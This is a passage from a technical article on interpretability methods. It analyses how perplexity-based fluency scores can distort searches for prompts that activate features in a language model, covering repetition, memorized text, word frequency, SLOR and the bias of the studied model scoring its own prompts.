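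Even a 3-gram penalty can hurt performance. *HAPO* reports a trial that subtracted the share of tokens in repeated 3-grams, with a weight of 1.0, from the training reward. Accuracy fell by about 5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 8% and 9% on two harder sets. The paper suggests that the penalty was too strong and that longer n-grams or a lower weight might help. Part of the reason may be that mathematical working often has to repeat an expression from one line to the next. Training a model differs from searching for a prompt, but a prompt search for a latent that responds to equations or code could have the same problem.

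### Floors on cross-entropy

Another repair is to stop rewarding cross-entropy once it is low enough. The optional threshold in ADAPT works this way. With a threshold $h_0$, the objective is

$$L(t) = f(t) - \lambda \max(H(t), h_0).$$

This version limits the reward for repetition without removing it. If $h_0$ is 3 nats, the "velvet" prompt counts as 3 instead of 1.88, so its advantage over average Pile text shrinks from 1.8 nats to 0.7. Raising $h_0$ to 3.7 would remove the advantage, but the search would then get no reward for making an average prompt more fluent.

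Graham and colleagues use a stricter floor, which rejects every prompt that scores below 3 nats. This floor would exclude the "velvet" prompt, but also some good text. If the scores of twelve-token Pile snippets follow a bell curve, about a quarter fall below 3. That estimate uses Pythia-12B's probabilities, and the share would differ for the models and the longer passages in *ContextBench*.

A floor on the average can also miss repetition if the text being repeated is improbable enough the first time. If the three opening words of the "velvet" prompt each had a surprisal of 11 nats instead of 6, the average would rise to 3.1 and the prompt would pass. A surprisal of 11 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 60,000, and a random fragment can easily be that improbable. A prompt made of gibberish and copies of it can therefore pass, because the improbable tokens offset the predictable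 ones. A repetition rate would catch this prompt, so a floor works better alongside a count of repeats than in place of one.

### Features that respond to repetition

Repetition is the correct result for some features, although all of these repairs treat it as a flaw in the prompt. In the 2024 experiments on Gemma 1 2B, latent 5373 seems to respond to the same token appearing several times. It was easy to activate, and the repetition was obvious even in the lower-perplexity prompts. Latent 330 seems to respond to prepositions in contexts similar to earlier ones. Both descriptions are the researchers' quick impressions.

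A strong repetition penalty would steer the search away from the text that activates latent 5373. The researcher would then see either weak activations or prompts that activate the latent for some secondary reason, and would have no sign that the penalty was responsible. The problem is subtler for latent 330, because a phrase such as "in Paris, in Rome, in Oslo" reads well, but a penalty on counts would still discourage the repeated "in" that may be what the latent detects.

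Such latents probably exist in more than one SAE. Yao and colleagues found features that cause repetition in GPT2-small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They amplified one SAE latent at a time while the model wrote, and labeled it a repetition feature if the output became repetitive enough. Switching these features off reduced repetition. However, this method selects latents by their effect on the output, and repeated input may not activate a latent that causes repetition.

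Without a penalty, researchers run the opposite risk of mistaking an effect of the fluency score for a property of the feature. They can separate the two by editing the finished prompt and measuring the activation again without the fluency score. Wang's edits would suit this purpose. To find out why copies of a noun affected a later prediction, he replaced the 30 copies with three copies, nothing, random words, related words, or 30 copies of "table". For a latent whose best prompt is a string of "quite", a high activation on a single "quite" would suggest that the latent detects the word and the other copies are padding. A high activation on a string of "table" would suggest that it detects repetition.

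## Stock phrases, word frequency, length and averaging

Perplexity can misjudge fluency even in text without repetition. A licence notice scores well because the training data contains many copies of it. A sentence about Tuvalu scores worse than the same sentence about France. Averaging can also hide one absurd token among eleven predictable ones. These errors follow from the definition of perplexity, so using a different language model as judge does not remove them.

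### Memorized text

Some passages, such as software licences, appear many times in a model's training data. After the first few words of such a passage, the model can predict nearly every token, so the rest adds very little to the cross-entropy.

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) examines text that models reproduce from memory. Among passages with at least six copies in the training data, the reproduced prose was mostly webpage boilerplate, liturgy, and software licences or other legal text. The reproduced code was mostly standard web-page code. Low-perplexity sequences were far more likely to be memorized than high-perplexity ones.

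Models also produce stock text without a prompt, and the type of text differs between models. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined 100 unprompted outputs from the model Comma. In 94 of them, a run of at least 50 tokens matched the training data, and 50 of those 94 contained a licence or copyright notice. All 100 outputs from another model, OLMo 3, had a match that long, but only 8 contained a notice, while 72 looked like code.

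If a feature responds to a single token, EPO can fill the other eleven tokens of a prompt with any text that doesn't lower the activation, and memorized phrases are among the options with the lowest self-perplexity.

Even unrelated stock phrases strung together can have lower perplexity than real text. He and colleagues collected the most frequent four-token phrases in a set of Wikipedia articles and joined randomly chosen ones into 256-token strings. Real passages had an average perplexity of 25.6 under GPT2-large. Strings made from the 100 most frequent phrases averaged 18.2, those from the top 50 averaged 11.6, and those from the top ten 4.5.

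Repetition explains part of this, since a string of 64 phrases drawn from a pool of ten must repeat some of them. But 64 random picks from a pool of 100 include about 47 different phrases on average, and those strings still scored better than real text. On the RoBERTa-based score, the top-ten and top-50 strings also did better than real passages, but the top-100 strings did worse.

Low perplexity does not prove that a model is copying. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) sorts predictable stretches of model output by the number of exact matches in the training data. Some had no matches, and others were common phrases with more than 50. A researcher can run the same check on a finished prompt if the training data is public, as the Pile is for Pythia. Many matches would suggest that the prompt has low perplexity because its wording is common in the training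 data. This is a problem if the prompt is supposed to resemble what users type, but not if "natural" means close to the training data.

### Rare words and unlikely messages

*Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (Kann, Rothe and Filippova, 2018) compares "He is a citizen of France" with "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". The sentences are equally fluent, but a model usually gives the second a lower probability because "Tuvalu" is rarer.

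The same problem applies to whole messages. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a string $s$ as

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

where $m$ is a message that someone might want to express and $g$ records whether they express it grammatically. A string can be improbable because it contains an error or because people rarely have reason to say what it means. GPT-2 gave "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

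Hu and colleagues tested the consequences on 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. When two sentences expressed nearly the same message, the difference in probability tracked the difference in how acceptable people found them. When the sentences were unrelated, probability was a poor way to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. This counts against using any fixed cut-off as a test of grammar, including the 6 nats that Thompson and colleagues use. For a handful of finished prompts, a researcher could instead correct each one by hand and compare the cross-entropy of the two versions. A large drop after correction would suggest that errors, and not just the topic, had raised the original's cross-entropy.

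Rare words do much less harm in matched comparisons. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), base models (those without chat training) chose the grammatical sentence of a pair 76.8% of the time on average, and word rarity changed that rate by only 1.5 percentage points. A feature search compares prompts on different topics, so it doesn't have the benefit of matching.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, the June 2026 study of ways to steer a model towards a concept, shows how large the effect can be. The scores for its carrot examples under OLMo2-13B are below, with cross-entropies calculated as the logarithms of the published perplexities.

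| Continuation | Perplexity | Cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.29 | 1.46 |
| Two plain sentences about the root and its vitamin A | 5.15 | 1.64 |
| A statement of London's population at the 2011 census | 14.41 | 2.67 |
| A fairy-tale opening about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 | 2.86 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 3.92 |

A question this short gives the model little context for predicting the unusual use of "carrot". If a search used these scores with a fluency weight of 1, the question would need 2.46 more units of activation than the repetitive text to rank higher.

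Five examples can only illustrate the problem, but it also affected the study's comparison of methods. Instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests), especially after further training on a concept, tended to write shorter text with richer vocabulary and more complex syntax. This raised their perplexity, although a language-model grader gave them nearly the maximum score for fluency. Across all 48 combinations of model and method, perplexity did not correlate with the grader's fluency scores.

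### Missing context

Even well-written text can have high perplexity when it is short, because its opening tokens are hard to predict. Wang and colleagues found that well-edited Wikipedia texts of fewer than 25 tokens mostly had perplexities between 100 and 1,000 under GPT2-large. Perplexity became fairly stable only above 100 tokens.

One of their examples is a pair of sentences about the emperor Nero. Scored separately, the first has a perplexity of 77.3 and the second 187.9. Together they score 60.6, lower than either. If the first sentence contributes the same amount in both cases, the second sentence's perplexity drops from 187.9 to about 40 when it follows the first.

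EPO fixes the prompt length, so it cannot benefit from this through longer prompts, but the lack of context still matters when researchers interpret the scores. A twelve-token prompt that would fit well in the middle of a document may look unnatural on its own, so a feature that responds to such text will seem to have only poor prompts.

Perplexity also depends on where the text stops. When Wang and colleagues removed only the final punctuation mark from each text, average perplexity rose from 169 to 280, though a few extreme texts strongly affect both averages. A full stop is often easy to predict, so including it lowers the average loss per token. A prompt that ends mid-sentence lacks this reduction.

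### One bad token among eleven good ones

Cross-entropy is an average, so cheap tokens can offset an expensive one. Suppose that eleven tokens of a licence notice cost 1 nat each, and that the search has replaced the twelfth with a misplaced token that activates the feature. The misplaced token costs 15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 3.3 million. Then

$$H = \frac{11 \times 1 + 15}{12} \approx 2.17, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{2.17} \approx 8.7.$$

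This prompt scores about 1.5 nats better than the average Pile snippet of the same length, even though one of its tokens makes no sense.

If a swap raises one token's negative log-probability by $\Delta$ and leaves the others unchanged, the penalty rises by $\lambda\Delta/n$, where $\lambda$ is the fluency weight and $n$ is the number of tokens. Here $\Delta$ is 14, so at a fluency weight of 1 the swap improves the objective if it raises the activation by more than 1.17. In a prompt of 30 tokens, the threshold would be only 0.47. An isolated nonsense token therefore adds less to the penalty in a longer prompt, unless it also makes the tokens after it harder to predict.

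The misplaced token shows up in two simple measures, the highest surprisal of any single token and the highest average surprisal over a short sliding window. The table compares the licence prompt with an invented ordinary sentence whose tokens have surprisals of 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 1 and 1 nats. The misplaced token has a stock token on each side.

| Measure (nats) | Licence prompt | Ordinary sentence |
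|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Highest single-token cost | 15 | 5 |
| Highest three-token average | 5.67 | 2.67 |

The highest single-token surprisal (negative log-probability) also flags good text, because a rare name or the first word of a snippet can have high surprisal. It also tends to rise with length, since a longer text has more chances to include an improbable token. A sensible threshold would be based on ordinary snippets of the same length, scored by the same model.

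A moving window is less sensitive to one rare name, but it can miss errors at regular intervals. He et al. plotted the probability of each token in one of their strings of stock phrases and found that the high probabilities clustered at the end of each phrase. If the surprisals in such a string repeated the pattern 8.6, 1, 1, 1 nats, the mean would be 2.9 nats, about the same as for the top-100 strings, and every four-token window would also average exactly 2.9. Counting the tokens with a surprisal above, say, 8 nats would reveal the joins between phrases.

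### The likeliest text is not typical text

Even with a perfect model of English, a search for the lowest cross-entropy would favor text that is more probable than ordinary text.

To see why, suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, which is about 100 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 70 heads. But there are about 3 × 10²⁵ sequences with 70 heads and only one with 100. The number of heads will be between 60 and 80 about 98% of the time, and 100 heads will almost never occur.

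The all-heads sequence has a cross-entropy of 0.36 nats per toss, and a sequence with 70 heads has 0.61. A search that minimizes cross-entropy would return all heads, and anyone who took that result as a typical run would conclude that the coin never lands tails.

Researchers working on text generation encountered this problem first. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) reports that choosing highly probable continuations produced bland, incoherent or repetitive text. Drawing tokens at random from the more probable part of the model's predictions worked considerably better.

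In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020), 146 crowdworkers rated text from GPT-2 across a wide range of probabilities. Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09 and then fell. At 30 tokens, the length used in the paper's main experiment, this is 1.94 nats per token, or a perplexity of about 7. Two examples that the paper classes as repetition have log-probabilities of −14 and −23, two reasonable ones have −74 and −86, and a nonsensical one has −229.

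Less than 0.5% of the probability lay beyond the turning point, so random sampling almost never produces such text, but an optimizer can reach it directly. In a feature search, the activation term counteracts this, so the problem should be worst when the fluency weight is high.

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that text seems human when its total negative log-probability is close to the model's entropy, which is the average negative log-probability of text sampled from the model. In their study, five annotators rated each story or summary. The negative log-probabilities of human-written and highly rated texts clustered around the entropy, while those of poorly rated texts were skewed much lower. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy received significantly higher ratings than texts outside that range.

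This is a correlation, and being close to the entropy does not make a text good. Meister and colleagues also acknowledge that neural language models don't meet the conditions of the theory behind the coin example, so the analogy is only approximate. The evidence is still enough to doubt that lower cross-entropy is always better.

A second model can share the first one's bias. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) describes a comparison in which two likelihood-based evaluators agreed, and a measure of token variety failed to detect their preference for repetitive text.

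### Correcting for word frequency and length

The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) compares a sentence's probability with what its words alone would lead one to expect. Kann and colleagues define it as

$$\text{SLOR}(S) = \frac{\ln p_M(S) - \ln p_u(S)}{|S|}, \qquad p_u(S) = \prod_{t \in S} p(t)$$

where $p_M(S)$ is the model's probability for the sentence, $p(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ without any context, and $|S|$ is the number of tokens. Higher scores are better.

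Suppose, with invented numbers, that the six tokens shared by the France and Tuvalu sentences, including the full stop, have a total surprisal of 20 nats in context and 30 by frequency alone. "France" has a surprisal of 3 nats in context and 8 by frequency, and "Tuvalu" has 8 and 14. The France sentence looks clearly better by cross-entropy, at 3.29 nats per token against 4.00, but the SLOR scores are nearly equal, at 2.14 for France and 2.29 for Tuvalu.

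Kann and colleagues found that SLOR correlated better with human fluency ratings than cross-entropy did (0.454 against 0.403) on 2,955 machine-shortened sentences. The gain was about half as large when the model split words into pieces, as current models do.

Later results for SLOR are mixed. The review *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) notes that SLOR was the most successful score in a 2017 study of how acceptable people find sentences, but that PenLP did better with early transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that SLOR did not work well with its models. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) tests six models on general statements about kinds of things. There, SLOR agreed with people somewhat less well than a plain cross-entropy score on the part of the sentence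 that states the property.

PenLP corrects only for length. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) gives it as

$$\text{PenLP}(S) = \frac{\ln p_M(S)}{\left((5+|S|)/(5+1)\right)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.8.$$

In a search with fixed-length prompts, PenLP's denominator is constant, so PenLP ranks prompts exactly as cross-entropy does. At twelve tokens the denominator is about 2.3, and using PenLP instead of cross-entropy has the same effect as multiplying the fluency weight by about 5.2. PenLP can help only when prompts differ in length.

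SLOR subtracts the full effect of word frequency, which may be too much. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, introduce MORCELA, which estimates the sizes of the length and frequency corrections from human ratings. The frequency part of such a correction amounts to putting a weight $\beta$ on the second term:

$$\frac{\ln p_M(S) - \beta \ln p_u(S)}{|S|}.$$

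Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives SLOR, and setting it to 0 gives cross-entropy with the sign reversed. Tjuatja and colleagues found that MORCELA predicted human ratings significantly better than SLOR for two families of models, including Pythia. Larger models were less affected by length and word frequency. But the weights were fitted to ratings of ordinary test sentences, so they may not suit the strange text that a search produces.

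Researchers have long used SLOR on finished text. *GenAug* (2020) made it the main fluency measure for machine-written reviews. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) uses it to compare pairs of Romanian sentences. It also shows how to get word frequencies for pretrained models by counting tokens in text similar to the training data, for which it used Wikipedia and a sample of web pages.

The feature searches described so far, including EPO and ADAPT, use plain cross-entropy. Putting SLOR into EPO's objective would give

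$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\,[H(t) - U(t)]$$

where $U(t)$ is the average cost of the tokens by frequency alone. The search could now improve a prompt by choosing rare tokens, provided that the context makes them predictable. Memorized text with unusual words fits that description, and so does a rare phrase repeated many times.

The "velvet engine Tuesday" prompt shows how bad this could get. Suppose each of its three words has a surprisal of 10 nats based on frequency alone, while the tokens of the sentence about the roof average 5.2 because so many of them are common. The SLOR scores are then 8.1 for the nonsense and 1.5 for the sentence. The nonsense was already ahead by 1.8 nats under cross-entropy, and SLOR increases the gap to 6.6. SLOR could therefore make a search worse, even though it helps rank finished sentences.

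The individual terms of SLOR may be more useful than their average. A misplaced "the" might have a surprisal of 15 nats in context but only 3 nats based on its frequency alone, a difference of −12. "Tuvalu" in the example above has a difference of +6. A test for the highest surprisal in context could flag both tokens, but a test for large negative differences would flag only the misplaced "the".

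### Aiming for a value instead of a minimum

If ordinary text has a typical cross-entropy, the search can aim for that value:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\,|H(t) - h^*|.$$

For EPO on Pythia-12B, a natural choice for the target $h^*$ is 3.7 nats, the average for twelve-token Pile snippets. The velvet prompt, at 1.88, would then get a penalty of 1.82$\lambda$, and average text would get none. Unlike ADAPT's threshold, this target also penalizes text that is too predictable.

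There is a precedent in text generation, where Zhang and colleagues discarded any text whose log-probability exceeded a limit and proposed setting the limit where human ratings start to fall. In feature searches, *ContextBench* similarly uses a range of 3 to 9 nats, but only to filter finished prompts.

A single target penalizes plain sentences that are predictable. Allowing a margin around it, such as the standard deviation of 1.1 nats, would avoid penalizing most of them. The target also has to be remeasured for every judge and prompt length.

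The averaging problem remains, and a target can make it worse. The licence prompt averages 2.17 nats, so the search could get closer to the target of 3.7 nats by adding a second misplaced token, which would raise the average to 3.33. Plain cross-entropy would penalize the second token.

Setting a target for each token avoids this. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) defines a text as locally typical if, at every position $i$,

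$$\left|\,-\ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) - H_i\,\right| < \varepsilon$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of the model's prediction at that position and $\varepsilon$ is the margin. A token that costs 15 nats where the model expected a cost of about 1 fails immediately. So would "Tuvalu" if the margin were too narrow.

Long repetitions can still meet per-token targets. After many copies, the model may assign the next repeated token a probability of 0.99. The token's surprisal is then close to zero, but so is the entropy at that position, so the difference between them is small. Memorized passages pass for the same reason, so a search with per-token targets would still need to count repeats and check the text against the training data.

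## The model under study as judge

Perplexity is calculated from a model's probabilities, and both EPO and ADAPT use the model that contains the feature. This choice takes the least compute, and for some claims about a feature it is also the most relevant. But a search that rewards low perplexity under this model will also turn up text that has low perplexity only under this model.

### Why researchers use it

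When the studied model is also the judge, scoring adds almost no computation, and no second model has to fit in memory. In Graham and colleagues' experiments, one EPO step on Gemma-2-2B took about 1.05 seconds. A second model of the same size would nearly double that time if it scored every candidate and supplied gradients.

The studied model can also score the exact list of tokens that the search edits. A judge with a different vocabulary would have to split the text again, and changing one token in the search's list could change several in the judge's. Using one model also lets the program differentiate the activation and the cross-entropy together.

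Suppose a researcher claims that a neuron detects misspellings of "example" when the model is working normally. Text unlike anything in the training data may put the model into internal states that training never shaped, and a high activation in such a state is weak evidence about normal operation. The researcher therefore needs to know whether the text is ordinary for this model, which is a separate question from whether a person would find it ordinary.

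In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) used EPO to find eight-token prompts that move a model's internal state away from an unwanted "persona", such as sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The prompts with the strongest effects were often fragmentary, multilingual or incoherent, so Saini et al. do not equate fluency with readability or correct grammar. They treat low self-cross-entropy as a sign that a prompt is close to the model's training distribution, and they test the finished prompts on held-out questions. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that penalizing high self-cross-entropy encourages prompts people can interpret, which is hard to reconcile with the incoherent prompts they found.

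Their position is reasonable as long as nobody takes the scores as a measure of readability. Its weak point is the inference that if the model assigns a text high probability, the training data contains similar text. This inference fails wherever the model's probabilities are wrong, and a search for high probability tends to find those places.

### Selection favors the model's own errors

Let $p_{\text{self}}$ be the studied model's probability for a prompt $t$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under some reference model. Then

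$$\ln p_{\text{self}}(t) = \ln p_{\text{ref}}(t) + d(t)$$

where $d(t)$ is the difference between the two. It is positive when the studied model finds the text more predictable than the reference model does. Suppose both models use the same tokens, and write $D = d/n$ for the difference per token. Then $H_{\text{self}} = H_{\text{ref}} - D$, and EPO's objective becomes

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda H_{\text{ref}}(t) + \lambda D(t).$$

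With the reference model as judge, the search would maximize only the first two terms. The third term rewards text that has a lower cross-entropy under the studied model than under the reference model, and each nat of this difference counts as much as a nat of fluency. For example, two prompts might have the same activation but different cross-entropies. The first scores 4.5 nats under both models, while the second scores 5.0 under the reference model and 4.2 under the studied model. Self-perplexity would favor the second prompt, and reference-model perplexity would favor the first.

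A search makes many such choices. If the 256 children in one EPO step all had the same activation and the same reference cross-entropy, and $D$ were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the selected child's $D$ would be about 0.28 nats above the average. The next step would start from that prompt.

The equation alone doesn't show that the studied model is at fault, since $D$ can also be large because the reference model is wrong. To separate the two, suppose that each model's cross-entropy is a common value $T$ minus an error of its own:

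$$H_{\text{self}} = T - e_{\text{self}}, \qquad H_{\text{ref}} = T - e_{\text{ref}}.$$

If $T$ and the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average zero, then prompts that score $x$ nats below the average on self-cross-entropy have an expected gap of

$$E[H_{\text{ref}} - H_{\text{self}}] = x \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(e_{\text{self}})}{\text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(e_{\text{self}})}.$$

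With invented standard deviations of 1.1 nats for $T$ and 0.5 for $e_{\text{self}}$, the fraction is 0.17. For a prompt 3 nats below the average, about half a nat of that difference then comes from the studied model's errors. The reference model's error does not appear in the formula because the search did not select on it. A poor reference model would make individual comparisons noisier, but it would not produce this half-nat gap on average. If the two models share an error, however, that error becomes part of $T$, so comparing the models will not reveal it.

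The drop in an EPO run is larger than 3 nats. Random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 have an average cross-entropy of at least 10.8 nats per token under any model, so a prompt that ends at 5 nats has usually dropped by about 6. If the fraction were still 0.17, which is a guess, the studied model's errors would account for about one nat of that drop.

The same reasoning applies if the "reference" is the true frequency of text in the training data. Optimized prompts will then tend to be less like the training data than their self-perplexity suggests, which weakens both the argument about normal operation and any claim about readability.

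This could matter in one of the experiments by Thompson and colleagues. They searched for prompts that align Pythia-12B's internal state with random directions, 50 at each of seven layers, and compared the results with the best passages from 100 million tokens of the Pile. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO reached the highest alignments. When they kept only optimized prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 nats, the corpus passages tended to align slightly better. They didn't apply the limit to the corpus passages, which are within the training distribution by definition. If self-perplexity makes the optimized prompts look more fluent than they are, a judge without that bias would reject more of them, and the corpus passages' advantage might grow.

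### Models score their own text favorably

He and colleagues tested whether perplexity favors text from the model that computes it. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and had each continue passages from the same collection. They then scored the continuations with the original versions of the three models and with OPT-2.7b, a larger model from a different developer. The table gives the perplexities.

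| Source of the text | Judge: GPT2-small | Judge: GPT2-medium | Judge: GPT2-large | Judge: OPT-2.7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 21.08 | 23.20 | 22.87 | 24.24 |
| GPT2-medium | 24.35 | 17.48 | 18.56 | 19.08 |
| GPT2-large | 24.36 | 19.06 | 15.04 | 17.20 |

OPT-2.7b ranks the largest generator's text first, as most researchers would expect. GPT2-small ranks its own text first, and GPT2-medium ranks its own text above GPT2-large's. GPT2-large also ranks its own text first, but this isn't evidence of bias because OPT-2.7b ranks GPT2-large's text first too. He and colleagues had no human ratings of these continuations and assumed that larger models write better.

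Comparing the four judges on the same text doesn't depend on that assumption. In each row, the generator's own base model gives the lowest perplexity. Theory predicts this, because no model can have a lower expected cross-entropy on sampled text than the model that generated it. That result applies only approximately here, because the generators had extra training and sampled from their 50 most likely tokens.

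He et al. found the same preference in a summarization test with two sizes each of BART and T5. Each of the four judges scored summaries from its own base model highest. They report that the preference extends to other sizes of the same model, but those differences are small, and T5-small scored BART-base's summaries slightly higher than T5-base's. They advise against using the same model to both generate and score text.

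The gaps between OPT-2.7b and the generators' own base models are small, about 0.09 to 0.14 nats per token. But the generators only sampled this text, while a feature search keeps the best-scoring candidates at every step, so its gap could be much larger.

More recent work examines whether chat models used as graders give higher scores to answers they can predict more easily. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues in which graders gave higher scores to low-perplexity text regardless of who wrote it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measures predictability directly. Answers from a grader's own model family had an average surprisal of 0.69 nats per token under that grader, compared with 1.38 for answers from other families. Accounting for predictability reduced the measured preference for the grader's own family by 61%, though the paper notes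 that a common cause could make the same answers both easier to predict and better.

Other results suggest that predictability explains less than this. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers with similar perplexity. Among the most predictable quarter of answers, graders still favored their own, clearly on a set of coding problems (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no preference) and barely on a set of health questions (1.03). *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports no significant self-preference when graders were not told who had produced the answers, after controlling for answer quality and grader strictness. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) pairs answers in different languages and finds a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a grader's preference and the difference in perplexity.

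These papers disagree about how much predictability influences a grader's verdict. Self-perplexity scores predictability directly, so the more relevant finding, which none of the papers disputes, is that models predict text from their own family much better than other text. An optimized prompt is also partly produced by the studied model, since the model's probabilities helped select every token.

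### The feature and the score share weights

Activation and self-cross-entropy come from the same network, so they are not independent measurements. An active feature changes the internal state that later layers use to predict the next token, so some features make particular next tokens more likely. If one of those tokens comes next in the prompt, a higher activation also lowers the cross-entropy, and the prompt improves on both terms of the objective.

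As an invented example, suppose the next token would have a probability of 0.01 without the feature, and the feature raises its logit by 2. The probability becomes about 0.07, and the token's surprisal falls from 4.6 nats to 2.7. In a twelve-token prompt, this lowers the mean cross-entropy by 0.16 nats. At a fluency weight of 10, that improves the objective as much as 1.6 more units of activation would. A model without this feature would not produce this reduction.

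This argument follows from how language models work, not from an experiment with optimized prompts. Whether the effect can arise also depends on where a search measures activation. A model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so activity at the last token cannot affect any probability in the prompt. Cardoso and colleagues measure activation at the last token, so the effect could arise in their searches only if the feature were also active earlier. Graham and colleagues use the highest activation at any token, so the effect could arise more easily in theirs.

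Some of the connection also comes from English itself. A feature that is active on "for" may make "example" more likely, but any competent model predicts "example" after "for" fairly often. The shared weights bias the score only if $D$, the difference between the models, rises with the activation.

A researcher could test this by subtracting the feature's contribution from the internal state at every token and recomputing the cross-entropy of the same text. The increase would show how much of the fluency score depends on the feature. The feature presumably helps the model predict ordinary text too, so corpus examples with similar activations would provide a baseline.

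### Fragments at the start of the prompt

Many of the prompts optimized for Gemma 1 2B opened with word fragments such as "increa" and "maneu", which are the best-documented case of a model's own quirks entering the prompts. These prompts came from 2024 experiments with EPO, which used 20-token prompts and fluency weights from 1 to 20.

The fluency penalty alone was enough to favor the fragments. This version of EPO draws replacement tokens from the model's own predictions, which could have produced the fragments, but the penalty still favored them when the researchers turned that guidance off.

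The incentive to start with a fragment can be large. Suppose the model assigns a first-token probability of 0.1 to a fragment and 0.001 to a sensible opening word. Starting with the fragment then lowers the prompt's total cross-entropy by 4.6 nats, or its average over 20 tokens by 0.23 nats, minus any increase from making the next token harder to predict. This reduction offsets a loss of 0.23 units of activation at a fluency weight of 1, and 4.6 units at a weight of 20. The incentive is therefore strongest in the slots with the highest fluency weights, which are meant to produce the most fluent prompts.

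Few documents in Gemma's training data probably begin with "increa", so the fragment's low perplexity looks like an error in Gemma's predictions for the first position. Another model with different errors would probably have given it a very low probability.

To fix this, the researchers added a chat-message opening, which also changed what the score measures. The model now scored the prompt as the start of a user's message instead of a document, which is arguably more useful for a chat model.

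Similar fragments appeared elsewhere in the prompts. One of the strongest prompts for latent 5373, which seems to respond to repeated tokens, contains "shenan", although the fragment does not repeat. Prompts for a latent that responds to "Hmm" include "unwarran". The researchers think the search probably chose "shenan" because latent 5373's direction strongly raises the model's output score for that token, and they note that the "Hmm" latent's direction also raises the score for "unwarran". If so, the cause was a link between the feature and the model's predictions, which the chat opening would not remove.

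The first-token problem was easy to notice because it affected so many prompts in the same place. An error that made one phrase or topic too probable would be much harder to spot. A researcher could even mistake that phrase or topic for part of what the feature responds to.

### Rescoring finished prompts

To measure how much self-perplexity overstates the fluency of optimized prompts, a researcher could score the prompts on a search's final frontier with several models not used in the search. The gap for each prompt is $H_{\text{ref}} - H_{\text{self}}$. Some of this gap will reflect the reference model's quality, since a weaker model predicts nearly all text less well. The researcher would therefore measure the gap on corpus text of the same length and self-cross-entropy, and subtract it.

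The results might look like this (all numbers are invented, in nats per token):

| Text | Studied model | Reference A | Reference B | Reference C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized prompts | 4.2 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Matched corpus text | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Excess gap | | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Here the optimized prompts are about one nat less predictable under all three reference models than corpus text that scores as equally fluent under the studied model. That would be strong evidence that the studied model's scores are biased. If only reference A showed a gap, an oddity of reference A would be the likelier explanation. A one-nat excess would also affect the 6-nat cut-off, since a prompt that passes at 5.5 nats would in effect be at 6.5.

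Models with different vocabularies split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so the comparison would have to use nats per character. The studied model should also rescore the prompts as plain text, because the search works directly on tokens and can produce a sequence that the model's tokenizer would never produce from the same characters. The published score would then be for a token sequence that a user could not produce by typing the prompt.

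The pattern of the gaps would help identify their cause. If repeated selection is responsible, the gap should widen during a run, which the researcher could check by saving prompts every few steps. If, among prompts with similar self-cross-entropy, the gap grows with activation, that would suggest that shared weights are the cause. Errors like the one on Gemma would appear as large differences at a few tokens, so the researcher should compare the models token by token as well as on average.

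There appears to be no published rescoring of this kind for feature-activating prompts. Graham and colleagues list dependence on a particular scoring model as a limitation of *ContextBench* but do not measure it, and Cardoso and colleagues do not rescore ADAPT's prompts with a second model. Thompson and colleagues remark, without giving data, that larger judges produced prompts that were easier for people to understand. The final prompts from their 60 runs on the "example" neuron would be enough for a first test. Each run has eight slots, so there are at most 480 prompts to score, fewer than a single run scores in two steps.

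## Outside models as judges

An outside judge is a language model other than the one that contains the feature. Using one removes the scoring advantage of text that is predictable only under the studied model, such as the opening "increa" under Gemma 1 2B. The fluency score and the feature also no longer depend on the same weights.

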